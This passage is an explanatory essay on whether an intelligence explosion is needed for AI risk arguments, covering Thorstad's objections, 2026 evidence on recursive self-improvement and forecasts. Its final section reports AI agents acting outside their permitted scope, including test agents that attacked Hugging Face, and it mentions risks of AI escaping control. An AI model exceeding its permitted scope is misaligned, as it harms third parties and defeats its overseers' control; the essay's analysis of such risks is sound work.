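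The leader could also have far more labour than anyone else. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading American developer will grow from a few thousand staff to hundreds of thousands, counting AI workers. The danger is greater in politics. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a ruler with an automated army and civil service would no longer need anyone's consent.

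Kembery describes a more gradual future in which models get smaller and cheaper and many people acquire them. If training costs fell as fast as the projection he quotes, a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost about $83 to train in 2029. No single developer would have a decisive advantage, and regulators would have too many models to watch.

He also suggests that an explosion could speed up this spread through what he calls a "slipstream effect". If the largest models automated AI research, they might discover algorithms that let much smaller models do dangerous things. The leader would gain these capabilities first, but anyone who learned the algorithms could then gain them with far less hardware. Whether power then concentrated or spread would depend heavily on how long the leader could keep its methods secret.

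Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the dangers of a US government project to dominate AI with those of a world of lightly regulated companies, where they expect developers to publish very capable models. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the government project and high under light regulation, but the risks of war and lasting tyranny as higher under the government project. They rate the risk of losing control over AI systems as high in both. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour a third course, an international halt.

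### Which arguments need an explosion

| Argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Armed groups can attack with small drones | Falling costs |
| Criminals can run capable AI models unsupervised | Falling costs, or a developer that publishes its model |
| An unskilled loner can make a pathogen | Cheap materials, and AI that makes up for missing laboratory skill |
| Solar power and cheap AI raise living standards | Falling costs |
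| AI systems escape their developers' control | Very capable systems, whatever they cost |
| One developer comes to dominate the rest | A large lead, which an explosion makes more likely |
| A century's inventions arrive in a decade | An explosion, or something close to it |

Someone who dismisses the Singularity can still fear a cheap pathogen, because Bostrom's argument holds even if the technology takes fifty years to arrive. Most of the everyday benefits that optimists expect don't require an intelligence explosion either. If the tenfold yearly fall in the price of AI that Altman describes lasted ten years, a given capability would become ten billion times cheaper. Engineers probably couldn't keep that up for so long without a great deal of help from AI, though, so there is no sharp boundary between arguments that depend on a Singularity and those that don't.

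Without a very large acceleration, only the last claim in the table fails outright. Domination by one developer becomes less likely, because rivals have more time to catch up. Developers also have more time to work out how to control AI systems, but they could still fail.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues against the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

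Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. A 1960 forecast, for example, predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

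The best reply to Thorstad is that the worrying consequences don't require anything close to infinite progress. Ten years at ten times the normal rate would produce the "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Predicting a tenfold speedup is still a strong claim, but a much less extraordinary one than the claim Thorstad attacks.

His next objection is that good ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first, and that AI researchers would face the same problem. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one.

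But more research effort can make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies put in so much more effort. With self-improving AI, each improvement would add to the research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. If one generation of AI doubles performance, the next improves it by 50 per cent, the next by 25 per cent and so on, performance levels off at less than five times its starting level. They think there is a roughly even chance that the returns are high enough to avoid this.

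The growth theorists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are more confident. They argue that explosive growth is hard to avoid even with conservative assumptions about how fast ideas run out. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that their result rests on some enormous assumptions, including that the spread of knowledge fully makes up for diminishing returns elsewhere. This objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it makes the dispute depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

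Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a program could do nine-tenths of its work instantly but the rest took as long as before, it would run only ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept that example, because research running ten times faster would produce a century's progress in a decade. They also expect AI to design much better experiments when equipment is scarce. The objection is stronger if AI can speed up less of the work. If AI could do only half the work, progress would at most double.

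The objection about physical limits is easier to answer. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Growth must stop eventually, but a limit prevents a disaster only if AI reaches it before becoming dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity and other inputs run short. They also put the learning efficiency of language models at very roughly one 100,000th of a person's, which suggests that algorithms could still improve a great deal, though comparisons with the brain are shaky.

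Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

Proponents of an intelligence explosion can now point to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which MacAskill and Moorhouse report was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. By their own figures, however, effective training computation grew more than tenfold a year, so Thorstad is still right that performance lagged behind the inputs. Describing progress as "linear" can also be misleading, because each gain of 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A straight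 line on a chart of ratings therefore represents exponential growth in those odds. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with making the next one.

### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, it could if

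*a* × *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, *b* is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They put *a* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *b* has to exceed about 0.15. This means that a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

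The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting little clear benefit from AI to estimating that it made them four times as productive. The gain per point was therefore

4<sup>1/16</sup> − 1 ≈ 9 per cent.

Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger. There could also have been a recent jump that doesn't show up in an average over so many months.

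Two of the authors test AI systems at METR. In its note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The pace of progress might not show whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. AI development could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress could also be rapid while the measure was below 1, for instance because companies were spending more on computing power.

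Developers are using AI more in their own research. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, higher spending doesn't show that researchers get more done, and making good decisions about what to do next is only part of finishing a project.

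Results were less impressive in a test by METR, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest had found 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that they contributed little. METR roughly estimates that people paid the same money would have made training about 4 per cent faster.

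This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR's test began after people had already made the easy improvements, so it is weak evidence of how AI would do on a fresh problem.

Forecasts vary as much as the evidence. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computation would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is of a different event, because an AI could build a successor without starting an explosion. Local opposition, which slowed nuclear power,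 may also slow progress in AI. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why cheap AI did not cause the incidents of 2026

The known cases from 2026 of AI agents acting outside their permitted scope involved leading developers' own advanced models. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, and the company was testing them. If the models had cost ten times as much, a small criminal group might not have been able to afford them, but OpenAI could still have built and tested them.

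Efficiency probably contributed indirectly. Better chips and algorithms let a rich developer build more capable agents and run more than a thousand of them at once. This is the performance effect, whereas the argument from Joy to Suleyman depends on the access effect.

But the known cases may not be typical. Large developers record what their agents do, and outside researchers investigate when something goes wrong. A small company might never notice that its agent had misbehaved, or might prefer not to tell anyone.
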